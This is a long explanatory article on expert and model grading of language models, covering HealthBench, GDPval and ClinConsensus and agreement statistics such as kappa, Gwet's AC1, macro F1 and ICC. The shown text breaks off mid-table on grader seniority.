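# Agreement among experts as a limit on evaluating language models

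## How experts grade language models, and how the graders are checked

In an expert-graded evaluation, people qualified in a field judge a language model's output. For example, physicians grade a chatbot's answer to a patient, or lawyers grade a brief that a model drafted. AI companies and researchers use these evaluations for work that exam questions measure poorly. Because experts are slow and expensive, a second language model often grades in their place, and researchers check it by measuring how often it agrees with the experts. But the experts often disagree with each other. Their rate of agreement has become the usual standard for the automated grader, and many researchers treat it as the highest score any grader could reach.

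### Work without an answer key

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing each answer with a key, but there is no key for advice to a frightened patient, because many different replies would be good. A reply can also be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one warning sign that mattered.

When a task has no answer key, different experts write different ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business cases, experts independently wrote marking schemes for the same tasks. The schemes had 10.7 items on average, and two of them differed by 3.6 items on average. Some experts split a requirement into several small points that others combined into one, and experts set different thresholds for partial credit.

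Evaluators have two main ways of grading responses without an answer key. One is to use a rubric, as HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 rubric criteria. Each criterion is a written requirement that a response either meets or does not meet, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them: a response gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose".

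A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Four criteria give points for explaining why she needs insulin (5), providing safety instructions (7), addressing her fear (6) and advising her to consult her doctor about doses (4), for a total of 22. Two more deduct points for invented clinical information (−8) and needless technicality (−2). A response that meets all four positive criteria and incurs no penalty scores 22/22, or 1. One whose only faults are ignoring her fear and inventing a clinical detail would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 0.36.

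GDPval, another OpenAI evaluation from 2025, compares models' work with that of human experts. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* gives the example of a mechanical engineer asked to design a test bench for a cable-winding system and deliver a 3D model and a slide deck. Another professional in the same occupation sees the request, its reference files and unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human expert, and marks the model's as better than, as good as or worse than the human's. The main result is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *GDPval* that the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

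The two formats capture different kinds of disagreement. A physician who applies a HealthBench rubric judges a response against written requirements. If she thinks the rubric omits something important, she can't record that in a verdict of "met" or "not met", so physicians could agree closely on the verdicts even if they would have written quite different rubrics. A GDPval grader decides much of the standard herself. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts often weighed structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness, and two professionals who weigh these differently can pick different winners without either making a mistake.

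### Replacing the experts

Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at about $86 in wages. They collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output. For the 220 tasks graded this way, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly one person's working year.

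Rubric verdicts are quicker, but there are far more of them. Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 verdicts when they used HealthBench to test the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Their coders also had no clinical training. Like HealthBench's designers, the researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to give the verdicts.

GPT-4.1 here is a model grader, a language model that gives judgments in place of experts. For a rubric, it receives the conversation, the response and a single criterion, and judges only that criterion. For a comparison, it receives both deliverables and picks one. Changing the grader may change the scores. Inspect Evals reran the full HealthBench with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's results, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, where OpenAI had reported 0.16. Other differences between the two runs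 may explain part of that gap.

A test of the grader is called a meta-evaluation. Researchers collect independent expert verdicts on a fixed set of model responses, run the grader on the same material, and measure how closely the verdicts match. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful example. The researchers sampled 159 items, three for each of 53 conditions, and had three senior physicians judge every criterion. The physicians had not helped write the rubrics and did not see each other's verdicts or the grader's. The researchers then scored each physician against the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settled the criteria on which those two disagreed. This gives a human baseline, the level one expert reaches when scored in the same way as the grader.

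The designers accepted the grader if its score was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score included the physicians' average. A smaller sample makes the second condition easier to meet, because it widens the interval.

The result of a meta-evaluation also depends on the reference label, the judgment against which researchers score the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical model graders, cites a study in which the same grader reached 0.83 agreement when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of the experts.

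HealthBench's public file of physician verdicts contains 29,511 cases, 94.1% of which were graded by exactly two physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). All the verdicts concern 34 "consensus" criteria, general requirements that recur across conversations. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, however, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria applied to only one conversation, so about 85% of the grader's verdicts were of a kind that the physician file does not contain.

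Researchers draw different conclusions from meta-evaluations. GDPval's experimental grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) still calls the grader "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and declines to replace experts with it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found its graders within the range of agreement between human experts, and used this to support scoring the whole benchmark with them. Researchers more commonly draw the second conclusion, although it relies heavily on a single comparison.

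### Four questions about a grader

The inference tends to conflate four separate questions: whether the experts agree with each other, whether the grader agrees with the experts, whether the grader is right, and whether the score measures what its designers say it measures.

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since the morning, and the model tells him to see a doctor soon. The criterion is "Directs the user to urgent care". One physician and the grader mark it as met, but another physician marks it as not met.

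The two physicians disagreed, and the grader agreed with only one of them, so its record on this item depends on whose verdict is the reference label. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, two experts give the same judgment of the same item, measured over many items. It does not show whether "met" is accurate, and accuracy presupposes that a correct verdict exists. Perhaps "soon" plainly falls short of "urgent" and one physician read too fast, or perhaps the wording leaves the matter open and no verdict is correct. Even a correct verdict would not show that the criterion is a good one, or that high-scoring responses serve people with chest pain better. Whether they do is a question of validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality, which researchers call the construct.

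Agreement also differs from reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that would recur with other raters or on another occasion. If almost every response meets a criterion, two physicians who tick "met" nearly every time will nearly always agree. But their few "not met" verdicts may fall on different responses, and then no one can tell from their verdicts which responses were worse.

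Pooling the judgments of several people averages out much of the random variation, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that the pooled label can still differ from the true answer by an unknown amount. Experts who were all taught the same mistaken rule will agree on the wrong verdict, and a grader that repeats their mistake will look perfect when checked against their verdicts.

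A grader can be consistent without being valid, missing much of what it is supposed to detect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a thermometer welded to one reading is perfectly consistent. They tested seven model graders on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, in a direction decided by human annotators. At comparable settings, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the wording-only edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. The test covers one narrow construct, and graders may do better on others.

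Sometimes a grader is asked the wrong question, and a better grader would not help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of AI agents working in teams. The study meant to count the falsehoods that agents asserted, but its grader counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable graders reproduced the same distorted result when the researchers used the original scoring method. Their agreement did not reveal the error because all three were answering the wrong question.

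Experts can agree closely because the grading criteria are narrow. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts. Its designers expected this because the rubrics consist of objective checks, such as computed values and required fields. The agreement does not show that passing those checks amounts to good professional work. Terminology can blur this difference between agreement and validity. *LiveMedBench* (2026), for example, uses "model validity score" for the agreement between its grader and physicians.

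### The ceiling claim

The idea that a model grader cannot meaningfully agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other is older than today's language models. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found versions of it in journals, university lectures and textbook authors' slides, and they reject it in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The idea is intuitive. If two physicians give the same verdict in 75 of 100 cases, it is hard to see what a grader that matched them in 90 would be matching.

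Richie and colleagues give SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar words are, as an example of the belief's practical effects. Its creators collected new ratings partly because programs had already reached the level of human agreement on older sets, and they thought those sets could no longer measure improvement.

Richie and colleagues think that most people who write of a "ceiling" mean a strict upper limit, while some may mean only that low agreement between people predicts low performance by machines. Several figures could serve as the strict limit. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), eighty trained raters scored the speech of language learners. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39. The correlation between one rater and the consensus of all eighty was about 0.6, which the paper uses as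 the "human ceiling". The theoretical maximum was 0.99.

The word "meaningfully" also joins two claims that need different arguments. The first is that no grader can get a higher agreement score with experts than experts get with each other. The second is that a higher score would not show that the grader judges better than they do. Borgohain and Mariathas come close to both. They describe disagreement between physicians as "mechanically capping" the score that a grader can achieve on HealthBench. They also attribute the slightly higher reliability of a panel of model graders compared with clinicians (0.47 against 0.43) to greater self-consistency rather than superior judgment. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, accepts only the second claim. It grants that a grader's agreement with the average of two experts can exceed the agreement between those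 experts, but warns against taking this to mean that the grader is better than they are.

Arithmetic can settle the numerical claim. Whether it holds depends on the statistic and the reference label, and one sound counterexample refutes it as a general rule. Agnoli and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, in which GPT-4.1 scored .707 against physicians, while physicians scored .681 against each other. Disagreement among experts may well cap the achievable score, as Borgohain and Mariathas say, but the cap need not equal the experts' score against each other.

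Such counterexamples do not bear on the claim about meaning. Testing that claim requires evidence from outside the agreement figures, such as patient outcomes, a closer review of the disputed cases, or edits known to make a response worse. A grader could exceed the experts' figure without understanding medicine better than they do, simply by always predicting the verdict most physicians would give. It could also fall short of that figure because it is right where the experts share a mistake.

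## What agreement statistics measure

In HealthBench's public file of physician verdicts, 77.0% of the individual verdicts are "met". A grader that ignored the responses and always answered "met" would agree with a randomly chosen physician 77.0% of the time. The physicians agree with each other in about 77.5% of cases, so by raw agreement this grader would score almost as well as a physician.

Statisticians have several ways to correct for chance agreement. Each compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the overall rates of each verdict alone, but they define expected agreement differently. The choice of method can change which of two groups of physicians appears to agree more.

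### Yes-or-no verdicts

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same verdict, divided by the number of items they both judged. For "met" and "not met", let *a* be the share of items that both raters mark as met, *d* the share that both mark as not met, and *s* the share on which they split. Then:

Po = a + d = 1 − s

where Po stands for observed agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Nearly all cases were graded by exactly two physicians, so assuming that all of them were is a good approximation. Agreement is then 77.5%. Each disagreement contributes one "met" and one "not met", so for 77.0% of all verdicts to be "met", both physicians must have chosen "met" in 65.75% of cases and "not met" in 11.75%.

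Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance (Pe) and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If the first rater says "met" at rate p₁ and the second at rate p₂, then:

Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Chance agreement is the agreement two physicians would reach if each kept her usual rate of "met" verdicts but assigned them without looking at the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

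In HealthBench, 186 physicians graded in many different pairings, with no fixed first and second physician, so it makes sense to give both the same rate, *p*. This turns Cohen's kappa into the closely related Scott's pi. Expected agreement is then 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, and kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.365, which means the physicians achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

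Macro F1 handles the imbalance in another way, by scoring each verdict separately and averaging the two scores:

F1 for "met" = 2a / (2a + s)

F1 for "not met" = 2d / (2d + s)

F1 is usually defined as the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the grader's "met" verdicts match the reference) and recall (how many of the reference's "met" verdicts the grader finds). The formulas above are equivalent to this definition and show that F1 is the same whichever rater serves as the reference. For HealthBench they give 0.854 for "met" and 0.511 for "not met", so macro F1 is about 0.68. The grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 on "met" but 0 on "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.435.

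These conversions are approximations from published totals, and Borgohain and Mariathas do not report them. They can be checked directly against the macro F1 of 0.681 between physicians that Agnoli and colleagues reported in October 2026, from a random subsample of 3,000 examples. The approximation gives 0.682, though so close a match is partly luck, since a sample of that size leaves a margin of roughly two percentage points either way. The approximation also slightly understates agreement, because when three or more physicians grade a case, a single dissent makes the whole case a split even if some pairs of physicians agree. When Borgohain and Mariathas count pairs instead, average disagreement in their models falls from 22.7% to 22.0%, which would give a kappa of about 0.38 and a macro F1 of about 0.69.

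The two statistics are more closely related than they look. For two raters and two verdicts, the formulas above reduce to:

κ = 1 − s / [2p(1 − p)]

macro F1 = 1 − s / [4p(1 − p)]

where kappa uses the pooled rate *p*. Macro F1 is therefore always (1 + κ) / 2. It contains the same information on a scale where chance sits at 0.5 instead of 0. A macro F1 of .681 may sound like agreement on two-thirds of something, but it corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

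### How the balance of verdicts changes kappa

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had two physicians judge each criterion independently. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians did. Yet their kappa was 0.51, far above the 0.365 for HealthBench's physicians. Their macro F1 was 0.756.

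The difference in kappa comes from how evenly the verdicts were divided. In the Japanese study, 48.2% of the final labels were "met". Using that rate for both physicians gives a chance agreement of 50.1%, which reproduces the reported kappa. In HealthBench, chance agreement is 64.6%. HealthBench's physicians would have had a kappa of 0.55 if they had kept their 77.5% agreement on evenly divided verdicts, and the Japanese physicians would have had 0.31 if they had kept theirs with 77% of verdicts "met". The two groups have nearly equal raw agreement, so the gap in kappa is weak evidence of which group judges more carefully.

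A hypothetical pair of physicians shows how strong the effect is. Suppose each gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the response meets the criterion, and that their errors are independent. They then agree on 82% of items whatever the mix of responses. Only the share of responses that truly meet the criterion changes in this table:

| Responses that meet the criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa | "Not met" verdicts that are correct |
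|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 0.53 | 69% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 32% |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots curves of this kind for several levels of rater accuracy. In all of them, the fall in kappa becomes noticeable once the more common verdict passes about 60%.

The low kappa in the bottom row can be read as an accurate sign that the verdicts there separate good responses from bad ones poorly. As the last column shows, when 95% of responses meet the criterion, two out of three "not met" verdicts are mistakes, so a "not met" from one physician is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the response. Many authors instead treat the low kappa as a defect of the statistic, since the physicians in the bottom row are exactly as accurate as those in the top row. But kappa depends on the set of responses as well as the physicians.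 A kappa from one benchmark therefore can't be carried over to another where models pass more often, and it will tend to fall on the same benchmark as models improve, even if the physicians grade just as well as before.

### The kappa paradox

In extreme cases, the effect produces very high raw agreement but a kappa close to zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990, and it is now known as the kappa paradox. In a recent example, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) asked three annotators per language whether exam and quiz questions depended on local or cultural knowledge. For Danish, 277 of the 300 ratings were "culturally sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84 of the 100 questions, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Yet Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only .25.

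Because 92.3% of the ratings were in one category, chance agreement was 86%. The annotators could exceed that by at most 14 points, and they exceeded it by between three and four. The Norwegian annotators in the same study agreed less often (77% of pairs) but had a kappa of .44, because their ratings were more evenly divided, which lowered chance agreement.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which Cohen's kappa can rise when one rater is consistently stricter than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* links both paradoxes to the balance and symmetry of the raters' overall rates. If the same physician had said "not met" in every split HealthBench case, that physician would have marked 66% of cases as met and the other 88%. Raw agreement would still be 77.5%, but expected agreement would drop to 62% and Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.365 to 0.41. A systematic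 difference in strictness is not a good reason to call two physicians more consistent. Scott's pi and macro F1 would not change, because they use the pooled rate.

Gwet's AC1 is the usual alternative for lopsided verdicts. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two verdicts is:

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

AC1's chance term shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas kappa's grows. AC1 is designed this way because, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although most of them may not be due to chance. If 92% of Danish questions really do require local knowledge, two annotators who both give that verdict have not agreed by chance. For the Danish ratings, AC1's chance term is 14% and AC1 is .88.

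AC1 has the opposite weakness, in that it can be high when raters agree only by chance. If two physicians each marked a random 95% of responses as met without reading them, they would agree about 90.5% of the time. Their kappa would correctly be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.90. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.890 for one pair of raters assessing dependent personality disorder. These values would result if the raters saw ten patients and one rater diagnosed the disorder once while the other never did. They would agree on nine of the ten patients but not on any case of the disorder. Which statistic is more informative depends on the purpose, and for an evaluation meant to catch rare dangerous responses, it is the kappa of 0.

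The choice of statistic can therefore decide which group of experts looks more consistent:

| | Raw agreement | Share of the verdict counted | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench physicians (approximation) | 77.5% | 77.0% "met" | 0.365 | 0.65 |
| Japanese physicians | 75.6% | 48.2% "met" | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Danish annotators | 89% | 92.3% "culturally sensitive" | .25 | .88 |

The AC1 values for the two groups of physicians are calculated from the other columns. Kappa puts the Japanese physicians first and the Danish annotators last, and AC1 reverses the order. Neither statistic adds any data to the first two columns. For yes-or-no verdicts, a reader can closely approximate kappa, AC1 and macro F1 from the raw agreement and the share of each verdict, but can't recover the other figures from kappa alone.

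### Scales, scores and larger panels

All of the formulas so far treat a disagreement as total. That suits a rubric criterion, but not a five-point rating, where 4 against 5 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with distance:

κw = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

The sums run over every possible pair of ratings, and *w* is 0 when the two ratings match. With linear weights, *w* is the distance between the ratings, so 1 against 5 counts four times as much as 4 against 5. With quadratic weights, *w* is the squared distance, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much. The two weightings can give quite different values for the same ratings, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states its weights. GDPval's "better", "as good as" and "worse" are also ordered categories,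 but OpenAI uses its own formula for them.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example 0 or 1 for unordered categories and the squared difference for scores. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each physician sees only a fraction of the cases and some cases get two graders while others get five. Strictly speaking, Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters throughout, and Fleiss's version requires the same number of ratings for every item. With two raters and unordered categories, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa, because alpha and pi both pool the rates at which the raters use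 each category. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, equates alpha with kappa in this case, but the difference is negligible if the two raters are about equally strict.

For continuous scores, such as the total a response earns on a rubric, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

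ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + residual variance)

"Variance between raters" is the part due to some raters being stricter overall than others. Some versions of the statistic leave it out of the denominator and measure consistency instead of absolute agreement. If one physician always scores exactly ten points below another, the consistency version equals 1 and the absolute version is lower. An ordinary correlation coefficient would also equal 1, so a high correlation does not show that two raters give the same scores.

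An ICC may also describe either a single rater or the average of several. When raters differ only by random error, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

If the ICC for a single rater is 0.40, the ICC for the average of three raters is 0.67. Papers that compare a panel of model graders with individual clinicians need to state which one they report.

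The meaning of an ICC also depends on which source of variance is in the numerator. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's verdicts to the identity of the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to everything else, and they call the first figure the physician ICC. A low physician ICC is desirable because it means that few physicians are much stricter or more lenient than the rest. They describe an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study as substantially higher. But if the 0.43 is an ordinary agreement ICC, it is the share of variance due to differences between items, where a higher value indicates more agreement, and the two numbers can't be compared.

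The 81.8% also includes more than disagreement. Their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder includes differences between responses that both physicians recognised. For yes-or-no verdicts, the ICC between two interchangeable raters is nearly equal to Scott's pi, so about 36% of the variance in HealthBench's verdicts reflects differences between cases on which the physicians agree. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points. On this rough calculation, the other 20 are part of the 81.8%, which leaves about 60 points of disagreement.

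The kind of judgment narrows the choice of statistic considerably:

| Kind of judgment | Example | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A criterion is "met" or "not met" | Raw agreement with the share of each verdict, plus kappa, AC1 or macro F1 |
| Ordinal | A rating from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, alpha with an ordinal distance, or AC2 (the weighted form of AC1) |
| Continuous | A total rubric score | ICC, or alpha with squared differences |

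### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: 0.00 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and offered them as a guideline for practitioners.

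Authors do not apply the scale consistently either. Hisada and colleagues call their physicians' agreement "substantial", although a kappa of 0.51 is only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Agnoli and colleagues correctly use "substantial" for a kappa of 0.61 between human coders and a program that checks whether a cited page supports a statement. However, they tested only 100 statements, and the coders and the program disagreed on 19. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.59, which is "moderate".

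The labels' dependence on the balance of verdicts is a bigger problem than careless use. The hypothetical physicians who are right 90% of the time have "substantial" agreement when half of the responses meet the criterion, but only "fair" agreement when 95% do. HealthBench's physicians, at 0.365, have "fair" agreement, but they would have "substantial" agreement if the same labels were applied to their AC1 of 0.65. This is one reason why *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1.

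Thresholds also differ between fields. According to James, medical and psychological researchers often want an ICC above 0.75 to call reliability strong. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa and the ICC are nearly the same quantity, yet a value of 0.70 would be "substantial" as a kappa but not strong as an ICC. James also describes a proposal to replace fixed thresholds with replication, which means repeating the annotation with new raters and comparing the results. For a model grader, a useful threshold would depend on how the scores are used. Ranking two models that are far apart in quality needs much less agreement than deciding whether an answer is safe to send to a patient.

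### Confidence intervals

Every agreement figure is an estimate from a sample of cases and needs a margin of error. Researchers usually compute it with the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. They then recompute kappa and repeat the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% confidence interval.

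She must draw whole cases, each with all of its verdicts. Drawing single verdicts would separate the two physicians' judgments of the same item, and measuring agreement requires both. It would also treat linked verdicts as independent. A vague response is likely to split physicians on several criteria at once, so twelve verdicts about one conversation provide less information than twelve verdicts about twelve conversations.

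The more strongly verdicts from the same consultation are correlated, the wider the margin of error on the agreement rate. The 911 Japanese items come from 77 consultations, about twelve each. If the items were independent, the 75.6% agreement would have a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. With a correlation of just 0.1 between disagreements in the same consultation, the margin grows to about 4 points. Hisada and colleagues therefore resample whole consultations when they compute their intervals.

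A "case" in the HealthBench file is narrower, covering only one criterion and one response. All of the file's cases come from fewer than 4,000 conversations. Resampling cases keeps each pair of verdicts together but ignores the links between cases from the same conversation, so resampling conversations is safer. Links between cases that share a criterion can matter too. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether longer criteria and longer responses produce more disagreement, and neither effect remained statistically significant once they accounted for the cases sharing only 34 criteria.

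Lopsided verdicts widen the interval around kappa in particular. Thellmann and colleagues resampled whole questions 5,000 times, and the interval around the Danish kappa of .25 ran from −.05 to .51. Only 23 of the 300 ratings were in the rarer category, and kappa shifts considerably depending on how many of those are drawn. The data are compatible with anything from agreement no better than chance to agreement that Landis and Koch would call moderate. The interval for AC1 was narrower, from .81 to .93.

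Resampling cases or conversations keeps the raters fixed, so the interval shows only how much the result might change if the same people graded other ones. When only a few physicians did the grading, a different few might have agreed noticeably more or less, and adding more cases would not reveal this.

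## Physicians compared with physicians in medical evaluations

Physicians provide two baselines in medical evaluations. In one, physicians grade a model's answers, and researchers measure how well their grades agree. In the other, physicians answer the patient's question themselves, and someone else grades their answers. "Physician-level performance" can refer to either baseline, and the two can give very different results. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agree with each other. But answers that physicians wrote without AI help scored 0.13, compared with 0.49 for models from April 2025.

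### The HealthBench meta-evaluation

HealthBench's grader baseline comes from its public file, which contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one of the 34 consensus criteria. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and three to five judged the rest.

GPT-4.1 then judges the same cases. Researchers compare its verdict with each physician's verdict separately, so a case with two physicians gives two comparisons, and they calculate macro F1 over all the comparisons. To score the physicians, they put each one in the grader's place and compare her verdict with those of her colleagues on the same case. The reference label is always one physician's verdict, with no majority vote or adjudication.

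Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's result for GPT-4.1 as a grader, a macro F1 of 0.709. In October 2026, Agnoli and colleagues repeated the calculation on 3,000 cases with 6,200 physician verdicts, drawn with OpenAI's sampling code. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. The replication shows that the published figure is reproducible, but it reuses the original verdicts, so it adds no new evidence about how physicians grade. GPT-4.1's lead of 0.026 is small, and Agnoli and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

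Agreement between physicians varies considerably across HealthBench's seven themes. Macro F1 ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.14 to 0.46. In the theme with the lowest agreement, physicians agree only slightly more often than expected by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases about hedging and 30.0% of cases about seeking context, the lowest and highest rates among the themes. If 77% of verdicts were "met" in both themes, as in the whole file, those rates would give a macro F1 of 0.73 and 0.58, close to the ends of the range.

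GPT-4.1's 0.709 is near the top of that range, but it should be compared with 0.681, because both figures combine all the themes. A grader could match physicians overall and still do worse than them on emergency referrals.

Inspect Evals instead scores graders on the same file against the majority of physicians. When a case has only two physicians and they disagree, there is no majority, and the score depends on how the software breaks ties, so it is not comparable with 0.709. The developers tried three inexpensive graders on this version, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found no statistically significant difference between them. Either the three grade about equally well, or the test is not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

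### What "as good as a typical physician" means

The HealthBench result supports the narrow claim that GPT-4.1 predicts a random physician's verdict on a random case about as well as a colleague's verdict on the same case does.

The "typical physician" here is an average over 186 people, and a few poor graders do not explain the low average. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians as outliers, but removing their votes lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

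GPT-4.1 and the physicians can have similar average agreement scores while making different mistakes. When two physicians disagree on a case, each fails to match the other, but GPT-4.1 always matches one of them. When the physicians agree, only GPT-4.1 can fail to match.

Based on the published figures, GPT-4.1 contradicts both physicians in roughly one in eight of the cases on which they agree. This estimate assumes that it marks criteria as met as often as they do. In that case, a macro F1 of 0.707 means that it differs from a randomly chosen physician about 21% of the time. Cases on which the physicians split account for about 11 of those percentage points. The remaining 9.5 come from cases on which they agree, which make up 77.5% of the file. If GPT-4.1's rate of "met" verdicts is up to seven points higher or lower than the physicians' rate, the estimate ranges from 9% to 15%.

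In some of the cases where the grader disagrees with both physicians, it may have detected something they missed. These cases would be a good place to start a review because the two physicians judged independently. Comparing 0.707 with 0.681 doesn't show how many such cases there are.

### Two groups of physicians in ClinConsensus

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second large comparison. The benchmark, built at Alibaba, contains 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight.

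Two separately organised groups of physicians graded models' answers to 250 of the cases. Group 1 had 90 physicians: 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 10 attending physicians (the next grade up). Group 2 had 45 physicians: 39 attending physicians, five associate chiefs and one chief. The comparison covers the 11 models that both groups graded, which gives 82,500 pairs of verdicts (11 models × 250 cases × 30 criteria), with one verdict from each group in every pair.

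Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 over the 11 models, compared with 0.681 for HealthBench's physicians. The difference comes from the balance of verdicts. The two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, and when verdicts are so evenly divided, a macro F1 of 0.772 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%, practically the same as in HealthBench.

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement was highest for answers written by DeepSeek V3.2 (0.837) and lowest for those written by Kimi K2.5 (0.706) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.715). They attribute the lower agreement to answers that were broadly sensible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

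One example is a patient with long-standing diabetes, worsening chest tightness and a blood pressure of 160/98. Agreement between the two groups of physicians, measured by macro F1, was 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to this case but only 0.253 on Claude Opus 4.6's. The lower score means that the groups gave opposite verdicts on at least about two-thirds of the criteria, so they agreed much less often than they would by chance. Careless errors would push agreement towards chance, not below it. More likely, one group accepted general advice as meeting a specific criterion and the other did not.

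The number of physicians grading each model may also explain some of the variation between models. In group 2, between 21 and 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. Average macro F1 was 0.81 for the first four and 0.75 for the rest. When only a few people grade a model, one person's reading of a recurring criterion affects many of the verdicts on that model. With only 11 models, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes the figures for individual models weak evidence about the models' writing.

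### Seniority and the choice of reference

Zheng and colleagues tested three graders against each group:

| Grader | Macro F1 against group 1 (mostly residents) | Macro F1 against group 2 (mostly attending physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
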